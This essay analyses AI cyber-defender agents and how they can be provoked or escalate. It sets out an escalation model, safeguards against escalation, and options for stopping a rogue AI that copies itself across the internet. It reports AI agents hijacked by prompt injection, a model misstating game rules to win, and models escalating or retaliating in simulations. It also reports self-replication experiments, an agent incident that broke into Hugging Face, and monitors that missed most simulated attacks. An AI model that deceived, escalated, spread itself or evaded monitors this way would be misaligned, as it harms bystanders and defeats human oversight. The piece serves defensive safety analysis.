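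Provocation means making a bystander look hostile so that a defender will strike it. Suppose a gang wants to disrupt the pharmacy chain but cannot get past the chain's security. It steals the chain's login at the insurer and uses it to send a few requests that exploit a decoy there. The insurer's defender revokes the login and asks the chain's cloud host to suspend the server that uses it. The host suspends the server, which also orders medicines for 60 branches, so the defender and the host cause the disruption the gang wanted.

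False flags make any attack harder to attribute, but in a provocation the attacker uses false evidence as the means of attack, to make a defender strike the wrong target. Requiring the defender to be more confident before it acts therefore helps less than usual. A confidence of 99% may be accurate for ordinary traffic but mean very little when an attacker has designed the evidence to produce that figure. The expected-harm formula has the same weakness, because it uses the same evidence to estimate the probability that the target is correct.

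It is more dependable to limit what the defender can do to the wrong party. If it can only block a login for 15 minutes, the gang can provoke it into causing no more than 15 minutes of inconvenience. But a defender that can wipe servers could be tricked into wiping one with some forged requests.

Current models handle misleading reports poorly. In *CLASHarness* (2026), other agents give the tested agent false or outdated information, such as a claim that a broken service is healthy. The tested agent must check the dashboards, correct the fault and hand the work over properly. GPT-6 Astra completed only 28.7% of these tasks, although it passed 66.8% of the individual checks. Some failures came from unfinished handovers, so the agents were fooled less often than the completion rate suggests. More reasoning effort helped little and sometimes made the results worse, so giving a defender longer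 to think may not protect it from provocation.

### When each defender answers the other

Suppose the pharmacy chain also has a defender, which detects the insurer's action against the pharmacy's server. It may treat this as an attack and respond. That response would look to the insurer's defender like confirmation that the pharmacy is hostile.

A simple model shows how such an exchange can grow. Each defender answers with k times the harm it perceives, and each overestimates the harm by a factor m. Every answer therefore does km times as much harm as the one before it. If the first action does one unit of harm, the nth answer does

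(km)^n units.

Suppose each defender tries to do exactly as much harm as it has suffered (k = 1) but overestimates that harm by 20% (m = 1.2). After ten exchanges, the harm done by a single response has grown about sixfold. If k = 0.8 with the same overestimate, each response does 0.96 times as much harm as the previous one, and after ten exchanges the harm has shrunk by about a third.

| k, with m = 1.2 | Harm done by the tenth answer | Total harm done by all ten answers |
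|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 1.5 |

If each defender returns k times the harm it perceives and overestimates harm by a factor of m, the exchange dies down only if km is less than 1, so k must be below 1/m. A defender that may overestimate by 20% should therefore answer with less than 83% of the harm it perceives, and one that may overestimate by 50% with less than 67%. Returning harm equal to the perceived injury, which many people would call proportionate, escalates the exchange whenever both sides overestimate. Even if both measured harm perfectly, they would keep returning a single mistaken strike at full strength indefinitely.

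One defender can stabilise the exchange alone, but it has to hold back more than if both did. If the other defender has k = 1 and both still overestimate by 20%, the restrained defender needs a k below 1/1.44, or about 0.69.

Human officials might take weeks over ten exchanges and could reconsider at any point. Two automatic defenders that each answered within six seconds would finish ten in a minute. With k = 1 and m = 1.2, they would multiply the original harm by about 9,100 in five minutes if nothing stopped them.

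Nobody appears to have measured m for AI defenders. There is reason to expect it to exceed 1, because a defender has a full record of its own losses and little information about the other side's intentions. The defender might also count attacks it blocked or harm caused by a different intruder. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues) reports a similar effect in people. Six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers, and the force escalated even though both people in each pair honestly reported what they felt.

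In a later experiment, *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, the forces levelled off instead of rising indefinitely, which suggests a limit to the model. If defenders' overestimates also shrink as the harm grows, an exchange between them would eventually stop escalating, though perhaps only after serious damage. Most of the volunteers who faced each other pressed less hard than those separated by a curtain.

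### Does restraint invite attack?

The main objection to answering an attack with a weaker response is that opponents will exploit the restraint. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some experimental support. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its promise. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it won none of these games against the other two models.

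*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Payne and Alloui-Cros, found a similar result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, which made them do very badly against hostile players.

Although restraint invited aggression in Payne's games, acting aggressively usually provoked more. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes, and the figure fell to 18% when a player actually used nuclear weapons.

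A network defender can also block attacks, which the simulated leaders could not do. A block makes an attack fail without harming the attacker, so a defender with a k of zero can still leave an opponent with nothing to gain. The objection is stronger for attacks that blocks cannot stop. A government may then need to penalize the attacker, but that does not mean software should decide how severe the penalty is, or decide it within seconds.

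### Do agents learn to be aggressive?

The model treats k as fixed, but training could raise it. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states with opposing cyber agents. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into networks, while the defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. They argue that without human oversight and procedures for managing escalation, the two agents could escalate to attacks with real-world consequences.

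Whether agents learn this depends on what their training rewards. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that misstated the rules of a coin-sharing game to claim the more valuable role. GPT-5 nano accepted both the false claim and the deal. An agent trained with a different method learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against the rest. SIPRI's scenario is therefore avoidable, but it becomes more likely if a developer rewards a defender only for stopping intrusions and doesn't penalize it for harming others.

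Language models can also escalate without any special training. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found escalation in all five models it tested in simulated international crises. More recent experiments suggest that a model's instructions have a large effect on escalation.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment with one small model playing eight countries for 14 simulated days. They ran each condition ten times. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48%. Some escalation remained in both cases. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, also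 found much less escalation when the prompts appealed to norms.

The goal may matter as much as the advice. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe AI players who avoided war in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, even after one side received new tactical weapons. The players used nuclear weapons in earnest only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each of the three versions only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Still, it would be prudent to tell a defender to keep the claims safe and available, not to eliminate whoever attacks them.

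The other agents around an agent can also change its behaviour. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. When all ten ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they committed no assaults, thefts or arson. In a town with a mixture of models, a Claude agent retaliated against others. Testing a defender against copies of itself could therefore miss how it will behave towards another vendor's defender. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where different companies' models can interact.

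None of these experiments involved defenders protecting networks, and several gave the players fictional nuclear weapons. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames played by language models should not inform policy without an auditable safety case, and that today they should be used to expose failures in the models. The experiments are good evidence that models can escalate and that goals, prompts and opponents affect how much, but they do not provide values of k or m for a real defender.

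### Limiting the damage

Limiting a defender's powers is the most important remedy because it works against both hijacking and provocation. The model that reads attackers' text should only be able to fill in a short form naming a session and one of a few approved measures. Ordinary software, which never reads the text, can then check the form against the organisation's limits and carry out the request. A hijacked model could still wrongly request a block, but it could not enter the hospital's computer.

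Limiting the defender's powers does not help when the attacker wants it to do nothing. The insurer could test for this by regularly staging harmless intrusions and checking that its defender reports them. The insurer should also keep simple alarms that work without the model, such as one that goes off when an account exceeds an hourly limit on claim downloads.

A separate overseer can catch some of the remaining mistakes. According to SIPRI, developers already use second models to check an agent's intended actions. But a second model that reads the same hostile text may follow the same instruction. An overseer that sees only the proposed actions and their running totals, and has the authority to stop those actions, would be safer. AI Now doubts that people can provide this oversight under time pressure, partly because of approval fatigue. People are more likely to notice that a defender has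 locked 40 accounts in ten minutes than to find one bad decision among hundreds of routine requests.

Caps on repeated action address escalation directly. SIPRI cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Some AI developers now use circuit breakers that bring in a person when an agent crosses a set threshold.

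A rule could similarly allow a defender three answers to the same party before a person must decide whether it may continue. The cap works even if the other side has none. With k = 1 and m = 1.2, an exchange in which one defender stops after three answers ends after six answers at most, which together do about 12 units of harm, compared with 31 for ten answers. An attacker might use up the allowance before the real attack, so the cap should apply only to actions that harm someone else's systems, and not to blocks on the defender's own network.

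A contact channel lets operators correct a mistake before their defenders respond to it. In 86% of the matches in Payne's games, the software replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one at least once, and only that player knew it was an accident. The operator of a malfunctioning agent is in the same position and needs a quick way to tell the victim that what happened was an accident.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested communication in 320 games between language models. In each round, the players chose to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking an opponent who did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while under attack. Two players ended up in conflict in 65% of games when they could not communicate, and in 42.5% when they could send public messages. With three players and no messages, the rate was 81.3%, which suggests that conflict may be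 more likely in networks where many defenders meet.

Chupilkin's games ended at the first attack, so they do not test whether retaliation would escalate. They suggest that even non-binding messages can prevent some first strikes. But a larger share of the remaining attacks were one-sided, so a reassuring message does not guarantee safety.

The insurer and its suppliers could exchange the phone numbers of staff on duty and agree on a few signed messages in a fixed format, such as one saying that the sender has stopped a particular agent. The defender's language model should not read free text from this channel, since an attacker could use it for another prompt injection. A valid message could pause any action against the sender's systems, but the insurer should keep its own block in place until it has confirmed that the agent has stopped.

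## Acting against an AI that spreads across the internet

A contact channel helps only if the operator can still stop its agent. An AI that copies itself across the internet may have no operator in control of it and may be running on thousands of machines whose owners did nothing wrong. If it also threatened a catastrophe, the usual limits on harm to bystanders might seem too strict, because almost any such harm would be smaller than the harm from doing nothing.

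In November 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study of the most drastic responses. The paper uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that acts outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. It considers only the worst cases, in which the AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the American government. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and the paper examines what each would require.

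### How likely is such an AI?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months (Hürriyet Daily News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Experiments that Anthropic published the next month give the warning some support. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could copy themselves from start to finish in a simplified test. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Such a model could run on cheap devices such as television boxes, and the number of copies might double every few days. In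 another test, a model left working copies of itself in several countries, so no single government could have ordered them all shut down (The Decoder, *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*).

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls a takeover unrealistic because the smartest current models need huge data centres and few places could host them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The sceptics and Anthropic may both be right, since a small model could spread widely but be too weak to cause a catastrophe, while a strong one would have few places to run. Vermeer's scenario requires an AI that is both strong and widespread, which these experiments do not show.

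### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. A government could try to use such pulses to destroy the computers an AI runs on. This is one of the few measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone.

The pulse might not destroy enough computers, and nobody can find out how well the attack would work without carrying it out. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres, the most likely targets, may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

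The electricity grid is probably more vulnerable to the pulse than the data centres are. Losing the grid might cut off the AI's power, but it would also cut off hospitals, water pumps and telephones in countries that had no say in the decision. The pulse would look exactly like a pre-emptive attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. An AI with backups or shielded machines might recover, while people would have lost the computers and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If the authorities know which machines to stop, cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better.

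### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three methods, which a government could combine.

| Method | Intended effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The largest carriers stop telling other networks which addresses they can reach | Most of the internet becomes unreachable | Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States |
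| The central servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numeric addresses, go offline | Names stop working | Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI can use the numbers |
| Staff disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables | Most traffic slows or stops | Satellites and private links remain |

The second method may be the easiest for the United States, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the central servers have their headquarters there. But it might hamper the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. Vermeer calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem". People need names because they cannot remember numeric addresses, whereas an AI could store millions of addresses.

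All three methods would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water supplies. They would also leave every existing copy of the AI in place, so people would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet.

### Releasing another AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. One is "digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would multiply across networks and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into new machines and adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

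Vermin are hard to reconcile with discrimination because they use up computing capacity that the AI shares with others. If a copy of the AI were using a tenth of a hospital server's capacity, vermin that took up the whole server would stop the hospital's work as well as the AI.

A more targeted approach is a "hunter-killer" AI that would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would need to break into machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because the restrictions that keep it under control could also make it lose. The hunter-killer's main advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

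Even an AI that follows its orders could do great harm by mistake while hunting a rogue AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it searches a billion machines, of which a million carry the rogue AI, and wrongly flags one clean machine in 1,000. It would delete software from about 999,000 clean machines, nearly as many as are infected. Welchia, a worm released to remove another worm, clogged networks even though it could only follow fixed instructions.

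Vermeer suggests using specialised AI first, then a shutdown to limit any further spread, and the pulse only as a last resort. The first two could interfere with each other, because a shutdown might cut the specialised AI off from the people who are supposed to control it. The AI would therefore need to stop by itself after a set time unless its operators renewed its permission.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

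RAND has also tested how officials might choose among such responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and advise the president, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyber attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are occurring worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

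RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The four runs had 50 places for players in total. Current and former officials filled 17 of them, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | What players wanted to do | How they would treat China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for conflict, for example in the Taiwan Strait | As an enemy |
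| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | As a desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks around the world quickly | As an essential partner |

The players recognised that these responses are mutually exclusive. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help search Chinese data centres. A wrong guess would waste time and could also make an opponent of the country that would be the most useful partner in countering a rogue AI.

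The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. The label suits stronger defences better than isolation, which could cut a hospital off from its records if they are stored in one of the isolated data centres.

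Once they knew the culprit was an AI, players in all four runs wanted to attack it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others objected that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The United States had no rules of engagement for such an opponent, and players asked for some.

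Four discussions among invited experts can't show which response would succeed. The players also had an advantage, because they learned in the second turn who was responsible. A real government might still lack that confirmation after a week. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Can a large enough threat justify almost any harm?

Proportionality in self-defence allows more harm when the threat is greater. If an AI would otherwise kill all eight billion people, stopping it with a measure that kills five million would save nearly everyone, including most of the people the measure puts at risk. Even a measure with a 1% chance of success would save about 80 million lives on average. On this reasoning, a government that refused to act because of the harm to bystanders would leave those same bystanders to be killed by the AI.

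The reasoning is sound if its premises are true, and few people would insist on protecting a server at the cost of human survival. The difficulty is that a government would have to act on estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will really kill everyone unless this measure stops it, and a 1% chance that the measure will work. The average number of lives saved is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 8 million.

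That still exceeds the five million deaths. But if the measure also has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, it causes another 10 million deaths on average, and the government would do better not to use it. (All these numbers are invented.) As with the expected-harm formula for ordinary measures, the answer depends on what else the government could do, so the 1% chance of success should include only success that a narrower step would not have achieved.

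Acting against the AI can even lower the chance of stopping it. Vermeer requires that an electromagnetic pulse harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than people's ability to survive and respond. If the pulse would harm people's ability more, a greater threat from the AI is a stronger reason not to use it.

Because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, even a tiny reduction in its risk might outweigh any number of deaths today, but only if the measure reduces that risk overall. In the example, the measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in 1,000. If a hunter-killer AI has more than a one in 1,000 chance of escaping control and causing extinction itself, releasing it makes extinction more likely. Nobody knows how to estimate either probability to within one in 1,000.

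A correct diagnosis matters even more. If a government were certain about the threat, the measure in the example would save 80 million lives on average and be worth using despite the risk of war. But it is hard to see how a government could become certain. Experts with access to long reports on the July 2026 incident still disagree about what it was. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, calls the attack on Hugging Face negligence rather than a highly capable AI going rogue. A hostile state could also imitate a rogue AI to provoke a rival into shutting down its own networks.

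A government would also be most tempted to use an electromagnetic pulse or a global shutdown when it cannot find the machines that run the AI, because otherwise it could just stop those machines. Without knowing where they are, it would have little idea how many of them either measure would hit. The legal plea of necessity would be hard to make for either measure, because necessity does not excuse serious harm to the essential interests of other states.

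A defender may do more harm to stop a catastrophic threat than to stop an ordinary one, but it must still try narrower measures first. The government also needs better evidence than it would for an ordinary threat, because its response could itself cause a catastrophe.

### Cutting off computing power in stages

An AI cannot run without computers and electricity. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even an AI much smarter than people would still be bound by the limits of computation and physics. Defenders can so try to take away its machines, starting with the smallest number that might be enough.

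| Stage | Who can act | Who else loses service | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session or agent | The operator or host | Almost nobody | On reasonable suspicion |
| Suspend an account and cancel its credentials | The host | The customer's other agents | If the activity continues elsewhere in the account |
| Disconnect a group of servers | The cloud company | Other customers on those servers | If logs show copies running there |
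| Cut power to a data centre or region | The data centre, the electricity company or a government | Everyone who depends on it | If copies there threaten lives and no narrower step can reach them |

Companies already have tools for the early stages. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

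Early action depends on noticing the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the system missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. A company that relies on such a system should also watch for simpler signs, such as unexplained use of its processors.

Delay makes a spreading AI much harder to stop. If it starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every three days, there will be about 1,000 copies after 30 days and about a million after 60. To stop the growth, defenders must remove copies as fast as the AI adds them. At day 30, they would have to clean about 1,000 machines in three days, which a few cloud companies might manage. At day 60, they would have to clean about a million in the same time, probably in many countries and with many different owners. If the copies double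 every three days and defenders then remove 40% of them, the total still grows by 20% each time.

The early stages are also easier to reverse if the diagnosis was wrong. By the later stages, the AI may have learned to interfere with remote controls. Some players in the RAND exercise suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and similar machines. Data centres would need an equivalent that staff can operate by hand.

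Staged denial works best against a large model, because the shortage of suitable data centres that Thickstun describes leaves fewer places to search. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed advanced chips that work only with a valid licence. Governments could then switch off stolen computing power without finding every building. But the licensing system would be a tempting target, since an intruder who controlled it could shut down innocent users. Countries with advanced chips would also have to agree to use it.

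Chip licences would not stop a small model running on smart ovens and television boxes. Zhou and Freeman note that such a system has no central point to shut off. Internet providers would have to disconnect infected devices and manufacturers would have to repair them, much as they do with ordinary botnets. Even a slow clean-up would usually be more proportionate than cutting off a country's electricity, because losing the use of a television for a week harms its owner far less than losing power.

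Vermeer recommends arranging cooperation before a crisis, so that companies and governments can act locally and quickly instead of relying on one country to act globally. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted international cooperation that included China, and suggested opening a private channel to Beijing in advance. With such a channel, an American official who found copies of an AI in a Chinese data centre could ask Beijing to switch off the servers, and would have less reason to consider attacking them.
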